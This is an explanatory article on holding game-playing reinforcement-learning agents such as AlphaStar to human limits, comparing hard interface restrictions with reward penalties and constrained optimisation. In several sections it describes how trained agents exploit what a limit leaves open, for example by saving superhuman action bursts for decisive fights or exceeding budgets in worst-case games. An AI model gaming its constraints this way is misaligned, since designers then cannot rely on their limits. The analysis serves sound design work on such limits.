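# Holding AI agents to human limits: restrictions on the interface compared with penalties in the reward

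## What it means to hold an agent to human limits

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a numerical score for how well it has done. Unless its designers limit it, such an agent can react within milliseconds, click on the exact pixel every time and see a whole battlefield at once. Holding an agent to human limits means giving it roughly the speed, precision and field of view of a person doing the same task. Most experience with such limits comes from video games, where people and programs play under the same rules and their actions are easy to count. The best documented case is AlphaStar, an agent that the company DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II and played against professionals.

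### The agent loop and the two places for a limit

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes learning as a loop between an agent and its environment. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of all later rewards, Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + Rₜ₊₃ and so on to the end of the task.

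In many tasks the agent receives only part of the state, called the observation, just as a card player sees only one hand. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the AlphaStar agent's lead developers, writes the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action aₜ given the history hₜ of observations and actions so far. Training adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more probable.

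The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment everything the agent cannot change at will, including a robot's motors and sensors and the calculation of its reward. A designer can enforce a human limit at two places outside the agent: the interface, through which observations come in and actions go out, and the reward.

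An **interface limit** is a restriction built into what the agent can observe or do. Software between the agent and a game might blank out everything beyond one screen, delay each observation by a quarter of a second, or discard commands that come too fast. The restriction holds regardless of what the policy has learned. Similarly, a governor on a delivery van cuts engine power at 100 kilometres an hour, however hard the driver presses the pedal.

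A **reward penalty** is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward when it behaves in an unwanted way. Like a speeding fine, it discourages the behavior without preventing it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small negative reward at every step for jerky motion. The arm can still jerk, and doing so increases its total reward if it gains more than the penalty subtracts.

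A penalty can fail to keep an agent within human limits. Suppose a game agent receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its designer subtracts 0.01 for every command that comes faster than a human could issue it. If twenty such commands in a decisive fight raise the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, they add 0.6 to the expected reward and incur a penalty of only 0.2, so training will favour them. The designer can increase the penalty, or let the training process adjust it until the average number of such commands falls below a chosen level (the idea behind the constrained decision problem), but the agent will still be able to issue them.

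**Optimisation pressure** is the degree to which training searches for behaviour that scores higher, including behaviour the designer did not foresee. Courier drivers paid by the parcel are under similar pressure, and they soon learn where they can speed without being caught. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They conclude that a designer should use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Human limits are almost entirely about how, so a penalty for inhuman speed goes against this advice, although the penalty on the jerky robot arm does too.

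Interface limits are also subject to optimisation pressure, because they enforce exactly what their designer specified, and an agent will learn in training to exploit whatever the specification leaves open. However much the driver practises, a van cannot exceed the speed set by its governor. But if the governor limited only average speed over an hour, the driver could speed for ten minutes and go slowly for the rest.

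### Why designers want human limits

The most familiar reason to hold an agent to human limits is to make its contests with people fair. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews matches between people and programs, from backgammon to the team game Dota 2, and sorts the complaints about them into seven dimensions of fairness. Input fairness concerns what each side can perceive, and output fairness concerns how each side can act, including its speed and precision. The other five are experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Contests between humans usually regulate only input and output, for instance through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat the remaining differences as skill. Canaan and colleagues argue that complete fairness on all seven dimensions would require a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

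Designers therefore settle for a weaker standard. Canaan and colleagues borrow one from robot soccer, where the rules should preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. Under the proposed rules, a robot may not run much faster than a person, and robots may communicate with each other only by sounds that humans can hear.

Even a short list of conditions can be ambiguous. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match in the game League of Legends between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team. His post, which the blogger miscellaneousstuff reproduced in *TLoL* (2025), required the model to watch the monitor through a camera with ordinary eyesight, and to react and click "no faster than human". Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported the speed limit as a cap at average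 human ability, but the post's wording also fits a cap at the speed of the fastest professional, which is much higher.

Even if nobody cared who won, researchers would still have a reason to hold agents to human limits, because they want to measure strategy rather than reflexes. Choi gives the example of chess, which becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search without any time limit, and an exercise in writing fast code, with hardly any room for planning, under a limit of one microsecond. The pieces move as before, but the game no longer tests what made it interesting. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that StarCraft II "was designed with those limitations in mind", meaning the limits on human reaction time and rate of action. Earlier StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of commands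 a minute or viewed the entire map at once, and whole strategies stopped working against them.

Canaan and colleagues cite an objection to such limits from the engineer Haomiao Huang, who argued that AlphaStar research is meant to help with real problems, so it is good if the agent finds a strategy that exploits its own strengths. They add that a very high rate of action, though unfair in a game, could be extremely desirable in practical work. This is a sound reason to leave the limits off when only the agent's output matters. It doesn't apply when the goal is to find out whether an agent can plan, because a win by reflexes doesn't show that it can.

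Makers of commercial games want characters that players find believable. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reports that judges strongly associate pixel-perfect aim with bots, and that bots in the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004 are often recognizable because they collect items without looking at them. Removing the superhuman precision often doesn't make bots believable, because many then play too badly. Players also notice more than speed and aim. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), participants faced three types of AI team and chose the one that felt most like competent human players. Those who picked the team that combined a language model with reinforcement learning mentioned varied movement, the lack of a fixed pattern and, in one case, a feeling that the opponents adapted to the participant's play.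 These are a few players' impressions of one game, but a cap on click rate would not have produced any of those qualities.

A fourth aim is behaviour that people can follow and predict. *CogniPlay* (2025) contrasts superhuman agents, whose strategies often disregard the limits of human thought and memory, with human-like agents, whose approaches a person could copy. This matters to players who hope to learn from the agent and to teammates who have to guess its next move.

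The aims call for different limits. A match against a champion needs caps near the champion's pace, but a beginner would have no chance against an agent with those caps. A researcher who studies planning can set the cap well below human speed, because winning with slow actions is stronger evidence of strategy. A game character needs to glance at an object before picking it up. Slowing an agent's clicks does little to help an observer follow a plan that depends on more calculation than a person can hold in mind.

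There is also no single human way of playing for an agent to copy. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that a child, an elderly beginner and a professional all play differently, yet all play like humans. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests identifying and excluding behaviour that is clearly not human, which is often easier than specifying what human behaviour is. Interface limits and reward penalties can both be used to exclude such behaviour.

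### StarCraft II

Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so players give orders continuously instead of taking turns. Competitive games are usually between two players, who each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. Each player starts with a home base and a dozen workers, who gather the minerals and gas needed for more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour.

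Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units, above all in combat, "micro". Most plans need both. Choi describes a raid with Banshees, aircraft that can be upgraded to turn invisible. The planning involves scouting the opponent's defences, putting up the necessary buildings, producing the aircraft and researching the cloaking device. The player then has to position, cloak, uncloak and withdraw the Banshees at the right moments, which depends heavily on quick hands. Without them, the player ends up worse off than if they had never invested in the raid.

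The map in StarCraft II is larger than the screen. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that opened the game to reinforcement learning research, distinguishes the detailed view of one area, which the player moves like a camera, from the minimap, a coarse picture of the whole world. A "fog of war" also hides whatever the player's own units cannot see. To gather information, the player must therefore send units to scout and also spend time and commands moving the camera, while some other part of the map goes unwatched. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts both the camera and the fog among the features that make StarCraft a game of imperfect information.

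Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, including those that have no effect. Vinyals and colleagues put the human range at about 30 to 300 APM, rising with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. The figure is easy to inflate. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the agent, shows one professional averaging 678 APM and attributes this partly to rapid-fire hotkeys. Effective actions per minute (EPM) exclude repeated and useless commands. Speed can substitute for strategy, because a player who can give each unit its own orders in a battle gets more out of the same army than one who has to command units in groups.

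### The two versions of AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained both versions to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then improved them by reinforcement learning in a "league", a growing population of agents that played against one another.

In December 2018, the first version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. The agent played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, so TLO, a Zerg specialist, was not playing his usual race. The agent also did not have to move a camera and could read the details of every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind then built a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game.

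DeepMind concluded that the ten wins came from better decisions, not from faster clicking and reactions or the wider view. Five days after the announcement, it added that the agent's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than those of both players, which weakens its conclusion about clicking. The lost game is weak evidence about the wider view because it was only one game and the prototype had trained for only seven days.

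After his defeat, MaNa said he had realised how much of his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

The second version followed in October 2019, with a camera view and tighter limits on how often it could act. It played all three races under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's public server. Vinyals and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the highest league, and place the agent above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84 per cent of them.

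TLO judged that the new agent "doesn't feel superhuman". He is an expert but not an independent judge, because he advised DeepMind on the limits and is an author of the paper. In DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, MaNa said that the caps and the camera made for compelling games, and that he could still spot weaknesses in the agent.

The two sets of results do not show how much the limits weakened the agent, because the versions faced different opponents on different maps, and the league behind the later one trained for 44 days instead of 14. They do provide an example of a single system with limits in both the interface and the reward. The interface included the camera and the action cap, while training penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the network that imitated humans. All of these limits had to work against the same reward for winning,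 which raises the question of which kind holds up better under that pressure.

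## Deciding which human limits to copy and measuring them

Whichever way a designer enforces a limit, the first step is to specify the quantity to limit, the number to set as the limit and the rule for counting. Psychologists have measured many of the relevant quantities, mostly with volunteers doing simple laboratory tasks. Their figures show roughly where human limits lie but are a poor guide to what an expert can do in a familiar game.

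### Reaction, pointing and attention

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to press a single button after something appears on a screen. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 adults, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and mouse. With this correction, people aged 18 to 24 averaged 200 milliseconds. Other large studies reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues suspect that hardware and software delays, which can add as much as 100 milliseconds, explain some of the spread. A designer who uses a published figure as the limit for an agent may therefore be including equipment delays in it.

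Most decisions in a game involve a choice, which takes longer than simply reacting. In a companion experiment, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. Participants took 550 milliseconds on average, and the youngest group took 472. An agent with a delay of 200 milliseconds therefore matches a young adult who only has to notice that something has happened, but is more than twice as fast as one who also has to decide which of two things it was.

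Pointing takes longer when the target is small or far away. Fitts's law gives the time t for a movement as

t = a + b · log₂(d/w + 1)

where d is the distance to the target, w is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, had 48 adults click on circles arranged in a ring. For the mouse, they found a = 0.28 seconds and b = 0.19 seconds per bit.

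Suppose a player wants to click on a unit that is 40 pixels wide and 600 pixels away. The index of difficulty is log₂(600/40 + 1) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the click takes 0.28 + 0.19 × 4 = 1.04 seconds. From 280 pixels away it would take 0.85 seconds. These constants come from tests of university members at only five levels of difficulty, so a professional would probably be faster. At these speeds, a player making one such click after another would reach only about 60 APM. Much higher rates must come largely from key presses and from clicks close to the cursor. An agent that sends coordinates straight to the game takes no longer to click on a distant unit than on a near one.

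People also slow down when two decisions come close together. In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026) showed 44 participants two characters in succession and had them classify each digit as odd or even and each letter as a vowel or a consonant. Participants took 849 milliseconds to answer the second character when it appeared two seconds after the first, but 1,425 milliseconds when it appeared after 50 milliseconds. Switching from one kind of classification to the other added 118 milliseconds on average. One explanation is that the brain can select only one response at a time, so the second decision waits. Competing explanations are that the two decisions share a limited capacity, or that people queue them deliberately to avoid mixing them up.

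The number of moving objects a person can track depends on their speed. Early researchers put the limit at four. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026) cites later work in which people followed eight or nine slow objects but sometimes only one fast one. In the paper's first experiment, 17 participants tracked four of eight identical discs for four seconds. They identified all four in 97 per cent of trials at the slowest speed and 82 per cent at nearly three times that speed. Tracking also became harder when the researchers added more discs to ignore. A rule limiting an agent to four units at once would therefore be too strict when units move slowly, and perhaps too lenient in a crowded battle.

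### Counting actions in games

Tools that measure actions per minute (APM) differ in what they count. Blizzard's *Game Guide* defines APM as the average number of clicks or hotkey presses per minute of play. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page of a wiki that players maintain, describes a tool for the original StarCraft that counts selecting a unit but not clicking on the minimap. That tool also ignores the first 150 seconds of a game, while Sc2gears' *apm types* gives 90 seconds as the default for a StarCraft II tool. These cutoffs matter because many players click rapidly at the start to warm up. Liquipedia's *Game Speed* notes that StarCraft II now always displays APM in real time, which implies that earlier versions sometimes used the game's own clock, so older figures need extra care.

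Measuring EPM also requires deciding which actions are useless. Liquipedia describes one tool that discards orders the player cannot afford, selections that no command follows, and repeated orders to move to the same spot. Some of that repetition is useful, because sending a command several times over a lagging connection makes it more likely that one gets through.

Screens per minute is how many times a minute a player moves the view by panning or clicking on the minimap. In *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, Peters, Esfandiari and West found that human players averaged 90 APM and 8.42 screens per minute across 45,834 games. Bots averaged 3,465 APM across 798 games against each other and hardly ever moved the screen.

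Repeated commands inflate raw APM, as when a player holds down a key that issues the same command many times a second. Peters and colleagues found one player who averaged 1,064 APM and two who averaged about 700. Those two switched between groups of buildings several times a second, and the researchers suspect such players used automated scripts.

Capping an agent at a professional's raw actions per minute (APM) gives it a large advantage. Suppose a professional averages 400 APM, of which 160 are repeats. An agent with the same cap and no wasted actions can issue 400 useful commands a minute, two-thirds more than the professional's 240. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely agrees with observers who complained that AlphaStar controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human. He adds that the comparison is harder than it looks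 and requires more than raw APM.

Even with equal EPM, a human and an agent would not be evenly matched. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes experts' high APM to "ballistic" sequences, which players learn and execute as a unit. A player's ten quick key presses may therefore carry out a single decision, while an agent can choose each of its ten actions separately, based on what it has just observed.

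### Whose limit, which statistic and how long a window

The designer next has to decide which humans to copy. *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 people who played League of Legends for at least 20 hours a week with 36 who played few or no games. With the right hand, the regular players reacted 45 milliseconds faster and took 117 milliseconds less to click on each target. The study did not record what computers the participants used, so better equipment may account for part of the gap. *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen* (2023) reports that professionals reacted faster than novices on every test, but it cites an earlier study that found no such difference in League of Legends.

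*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* uses a racing game to show how much the choice of which people to copy can matter. An agent rewarded for resembling the best recorded human drives took 35.5 seconds a lap, almost the same as a professional. Another, rewarded for resembling over-cautious human drivers, took 52.0 seconds, about ten seconds more than the average human.

The choice of statistic matters just as much. A cap at the human mean forbids much of what people ordinarily do. A cap at the human maximum depends on the most extreme record in the data. In the replays that Peters and colleagues studied, that cap would have come from the three suspicious players, who account for only three of as many as 91,668 individual performances. A cap at the 99.9th percentile would exclude the highest 92 or so performances, including those three.

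Percentiles cause a different problem when they describe moments of play instead of players. Suppose a designer counts the actions in every second of a professional's games and caps the agent at the 99.9th percentile. The professional exceeds that rate in one second out of a thousand, or about once every 17 minutes, but the agent could keep it up for the whole game. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak rates were substantially below those of humans, which rules out superhuman peaks but doesn't show how often the agent came near its own peak. A cap on the peak needs a second limit on how much of the game the agent may spend near it.

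A longer averaging window lets an agent save up more actions for a burst. Under a cap of 300 actions in any minute, it could issue all 300 in ten seconds of fighting, at 30 a second, and none in the other fifty. A cap of five actions in any second has the same average and prevents this, but it is too strict for a fair match because professionals spike above 500 actions a minute, which is more than eight a second. One solution is to apply a short and a long window together, each with its own cap. Replay analyses that measure professionals' speed in combat can be used to set the cap for the short window.

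### Separate limits and joint limits

Even well-chosen limits can fail in combination. The table below uses invented figures for two players, one fast and one careful. The designer sets each limit at the better of the two players' values.

| | Fast player | Careful player | Limit | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a response | 400 ms | 550 ms | at least 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Wrong choices | 12% | 3% | at least 3% | 3% |
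| Actions per minute | 400 | 200 | at most 400 | 400 |
| Repeated or useless actions | 40% | 10% | at least 10% | 10% |
| Effective actions per minute | 240 | 180 | none | 360 |

The agent obeys every limit, yet it chooses as quickly as the fast player and makes mistakes as rarely as the careful one. It also issues 1.5 times as many effective actions as the fast player and twice as many as the careful one. Optimisation is likely to produce this outcome because each improvement helps the agent win and no limit prevents it.

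People trade speed against accuracy. In the experiment by Hirsch and colleagues, when the second character followed the first almost at once, participants took 1,063 milliseconds over the first and made 3.8 per cent errors. When the second came two seconds later, they took 967 milliseconds and made 6.0 per cent errors. The review *The relationship between esports and cognitive function* (2026) describes 14 professional Overwatch players who reacted faster but made more errors on the same kind of test.

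The trade-off is weaker between people than within one person. In the choice experiment by Woods and colleagues, slower participants tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.32. In Szabo and colleagues' study, League of Legends players were faster than the other participants on a choice task and just as accurate, though the task was too easy to reveal much, because at least three-quarters of each group scored 100 per cent. Some people are both quick and careful, so a joint limit on speed and accuracy has to come from measuring both in the same people.

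Throughput already provides such a measure for pointing. It is the difficulty of a movement, in bits, divided by the time the movement takes. The difficulty calculation uses an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of where the clicks land, in place of the target's width. Someone who hurries and scatters clicks has a larger effective width and so gets less credit for speed. Pino and colleagues measured an average of 5.17 bits per second with the mouse in the ring task. Suppose an agent takes 1.04 seconds, as a human would, to make the 600-pixel movement, but its clicks have a standard deviation of only one pixel. Its effective width is 4.133 pixels, and the difficulty is log₂(600/4.133 + 1), or about 7.2 bits. Its throughput is therefore 6.9 bits per second, a third above the human average. A throughput cap would catch this agent, and adding motor noise to its clicks, as some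 designers do, would lower its throughput.

No comparable formula covers reaction, pointing, attention and action rate together. A designer could tabulate which combinations occur in human play, but there would soon be too many for the data to cover. Six quantities with ten levels each give a million combinations, more than ten times the number of human performances that Peters and colleagues had.

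### Ruling out what is clearly inhuman

In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Chiu-Chou Lin doubts that anyone can list what makes behaviour human. Lin borrows the idea of family resemblance from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. Similarly, one agent may seem human because it moves smoothly, another because it avoids risk, and a third because it follows conversational etiquette.

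Lin therefore prefers to exclude clearly inhuman behaviour, an approach Lin calls a "negative definition". Examples include a camera that shakes rapidly, a character that spins aimlessly, and small movements that repeat without getting anywhere. The designer then doesn't have to choose one person or style to copy. The approach suits physical limits better than social ones, because norms of polite or cooperative play differ between cultures.

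Each item on the list still has to become a rule that software can check, and two rules for the same fault can give different results. Lin tried two in 14 first-person games. One penalised patterns of shaking and spinning in the agent's actions, and the other penalised returning to a situation from the previous eight steps. In one game, the first rule reduced the measured fault by 97.6 per cent and the second by 7 per cent. In a maze game, both removed nearly all of it, but the agent's score fell from 16.6 to 2.1 under the first rule and to zero under the second. The rules may have suppressed movements the agent needed. Lin acknowledges that people also go back and forth when scanning their surroundings.

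A rule based on actions per minute (APM) can misjudge both humans and bots. Peters and colleagues put the peak for professionals at 600 APM and report that most bots play well above it. A cut-off there would flag a professional who averaged 678 with the help of rapid-fire hotkeys, while AlphaStar, despite its fast bursts, did not stand out so clearly. A better clue was that neither AlphaStar nor any other bot in the comparison used control groups, the hotkeys people use to select a set of units. A list of inhuman acts can easily miss this kind of omission.

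Exclusion also does not set how much of a fault to allow. A person may shake the camera once in alarm, so the designer still has to choose a statistic, a threshold and a time window for every item. Any behaviour that nobody thought to list is still permitted. This includes the behaviour of the agent in the table, which does nothing strange on any single measure. An agent is likely to learn to exploit such gaps during training, so designers need to watch it play and extend the list as they go.

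## Choosing between a hard limit and a penalty

Once designers have settled on a limit and a rule for counting, they have to decide how to enforce it. Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could learn. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost, meaning the amount of unwanted behaviour in a game, such as the number of actions above a human rate. An interface limit shrinks the set, so that training searches for

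max R(π) over all π in Π′

where Π′ contains only the policies that are possible through the restricted interface. A penalty leaves the whole set within reach and changes the score:

max R(π) − w · C(π) over all π in Π

where w is the price of one unit of cost. A policy that fights in superhuman bursts does not exist in the smaller set. In the larger set it ranks lower than it did before, but it can still come out on top. The penalty also stops working when training ends. During a match the agent simply runs the policy that training produced, while interface software goes on discarding commands.

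Governments face the same choice when they regulate pollution, which they can either cap or tax. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that, under the usual assumptions, the two are equivalent for a regulator with complete knowledge. They differ when the regulator is uncertain. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains that a fixed price determines how much firms will spend to remove one more unit of pollution but lets the total vary, while a fixed quantity does the reverse. Similarly, a penalty determines how useful a fast action must be before the agent takes it, but not how many fast actions the agent will take. An interface limit sets that number but leaves open how much playing strength the agent gives up. Designers are usually in the position of the uncertain regulator, because they rarely know before training how much speed will be worth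 to the trained policy.

### The price of a burst

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and a burst of 40 extra actions raises the chance of winning by 0.30. At a penalty of 0.005 per action, the total penalty for the burst is 40 × 0.005 = 0.20, so the burst still increases the expected reward. At 0.01 per action the total is 0.40, so training will steer the agent away from it. The break-even penalty is 0.30 / 40 = 0.0075 per action.

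The higher penalty also deters every ordinary action that adds less than 0.01 to the chance of winning, which in StarCraft is nearly all of them. A player who averages 200 actions a minute issues 3,000 in a 15-minute game. The penalties would total 30 at the higher setting and 15 at the lower one, while the reward for winning is 1. An agent penalized for every action would therefore get a higher total reward by doing nothing and losing. To avoid this, the designer has to penalize only actions above some rate, which requires choosing a threshold and an averaging window, just as an interface limit does.

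Even then, the penalty per action is the same for every burst. At 0.01 each, 40 fast actions incur a total penalty of 0.40. This outweighs the benefit if they raise the chance of winning by 0.30, but not if they raise it by 0.60 in a decisive battle. The penalty therefore removes the bursts that matter least and leaves the ones that decide games. The agent can also shorten a burst. If the ten most useful actions account for half of the original gain of 0.30, they add 0.15 and incur a penalty of only 0.10.

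People can treat penalties as prices too. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a group of day-care centres where parents were fined for collecting their children late. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall when the fine was removed. An agent has no sense of obligation that a fine could displace, so a penalty should not make it burst more often, but the penalty is also its only reason to hold back.

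### The constrained decision problem

Instead of guessing a price, the designer can state how much unwanted behaviour is acceptable and let the training process find the price. This is the constrained decision problem, which researchers call a constrained Markov decision process:

max R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget, for example ten excess actions per game. A common way to solve it is to combine the reward and the constraint into one function, the Lagrangian:

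L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, while a second process adjusts λ to make L as small as possible. If the agent is over budget, C(π) − d is positive and a higher λ makes L smaller, so λ rises. If the agent is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. After each batch of games the update is

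new λ = max(0, λ + η · (c − d))

where c is the average cost in the batch and η is a small step size. Between updates λ is constant, so the agent trains on an ordinary reward with an ordinary penalty.

The table applies this to the burst of 40 actions, with a budget of 10 excess actions per game and a step size of 0.0001. It assumes that the agent fully relearns its best policy after each update and must make either the whole burst or none of it.

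| Batch | λ | Price of the burst | Excess actions per game | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 40 | +0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 40 | +0.003 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 40 | +0.003 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.28 | 40 | +0.003 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.001 |

From the fourth batch on, the multiplier oscillates around the break-even value of 0.0075. The agent bursts in one batch out of four, so its long-run average is exactly 10, but none of its policies averages 10. If the designer stops training after the sixth batch, the agent bursts in every game and averages four times its budget, whereas after the seventh it never bursts.

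Constrained reinforcement learning has a practical advantage over setting penalty weights by hand, because the designer directly enters how often each requirement must be met. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the method on video-game characters, carried out partly at a laboratory of the games company Ubisoft. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, and it had to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time each. Penalties that were too small had no effect, and penalties that were too large distracted the character from its goal. With two of the requirements, only two of 49 combinations of penalty weights produced a character that met both and still did its job well. With all three, none of 343 did.

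A stated budget is also easier to audit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, so lowering it can look like routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement. Raising a budget from ten excess actions to twenty is plainly a change to the rule. Anyone judging whether an agent keeps to human limits can check its games against the budget, but can't check them against a penalty weight such as 0.0075.

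A constraint enforced through a multiplier is still a reward penalty, so if training ends with the multiplier at the wrong value, nothing stops the agent from exceeding the limit in bursts of actions.

### Limits on an average

The constraint applies only to the expectation C(π), so an agent allowed an average of ten excess actions per game can issue a hundred in one game out of ten and none in the other nine. It could save the excess actions for games it would otherwise lose. The multiplier doesn't prevent this, because its update depends only on the average.

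Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how large the gap can be. They trained agents to navigate simulated rooms full of hazards, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode, and then ran each trained agent for 100 episodes. They calculated the average cost of the worst ten episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Across nine combinations of method and task, this figure was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average, so they mainly show that the methods failed to meet their own aim, rather than that the aim was too weak. The ninth is better evidence that the aim was too weak, because its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139.

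*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from stricter constraints. Chance constraints limit the probability of a violation, state-wise constraints apply at each moment, and almost-sure constraints must hold with probability one. One way to aim for an almost-sure constraint is to include the remaining budget in what the agent observes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out. No later win can make up for that, so in theory the penalty works like a hard limit.

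In practice the penalty has to be finite, and the agent has to learn to avoid it. Tetteh and Fleming tested a finite penalty and three other kinds of stricter constraint on a navigation task with dense hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the agents' scores fell towards zero, but the worst episodes stayed far over budget. Results were better on simulated running tasks with a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial violations, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept scores up. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high-scoring. If so, an agent that can win at human speed should be able to learn to give up its bursts of faster play, but an agent that needs those bursts to win may start playing badly before it gives them up.

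An interface limit doesn't depend on the agent learning to comply. If the limit is ten excess actions per game, software can count them and discard any after the tenth, which keeps every game within the limit, including the first game of training.

### When a fixed penalty gives the same answer

A fixed penalty is simpler than a multiplier that keeps changing, and Ramirez and colleagues describe when it can give the same result. If the objective and the constraints are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in), and the penalty weight equals the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, then that optimum is also a best solution of the penalised problem. If the objective is strictly convex, it is the only best solution. The designer still has to find the weight, which usually takes repeated training runs, and neural networks rarely meet the convexity condition.

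They also give a small example in which every penalty weight fails. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x. For any weight c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is larger than it needs to be. At c = 1, the two ends tie. The penalised function is shaped like an arch, so its minimum is always at an end of the range and never at π/6.

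An agent that can choose at random whether to burst can average 10 excess actions per game by bursting in a quarter of its games, even if each game allows only a full burst or none. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in constrained reinforcement learning there is always a multiplier at which the Lagrangian's best value equals the best value of the constrained problem. But many policies may tie for that value. With a penalty of 0.0075 per excess action, a burst gains 0.30 and loses 0.30 to the penalty. Bursting always, never or in a quarter of games therefore scores the same, so the reward doesn't steer training towards a quarter.

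Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that monitors two regions, A and B, from a base. At each step, the robot must leave if it is at the base, and may stay or return to base if it is in a region. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by a coin toss, which gives a third of the time in each place. No fixed weighting of rewards leads the robot to this solution. Suppose the designer gives it 1 point for each step at the base and fixed numbers of points for steps in A and B. If both regions are worth less than 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, leaving too little for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays there permanently. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same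 number of points, so the robot has no reason to prefer the solution.

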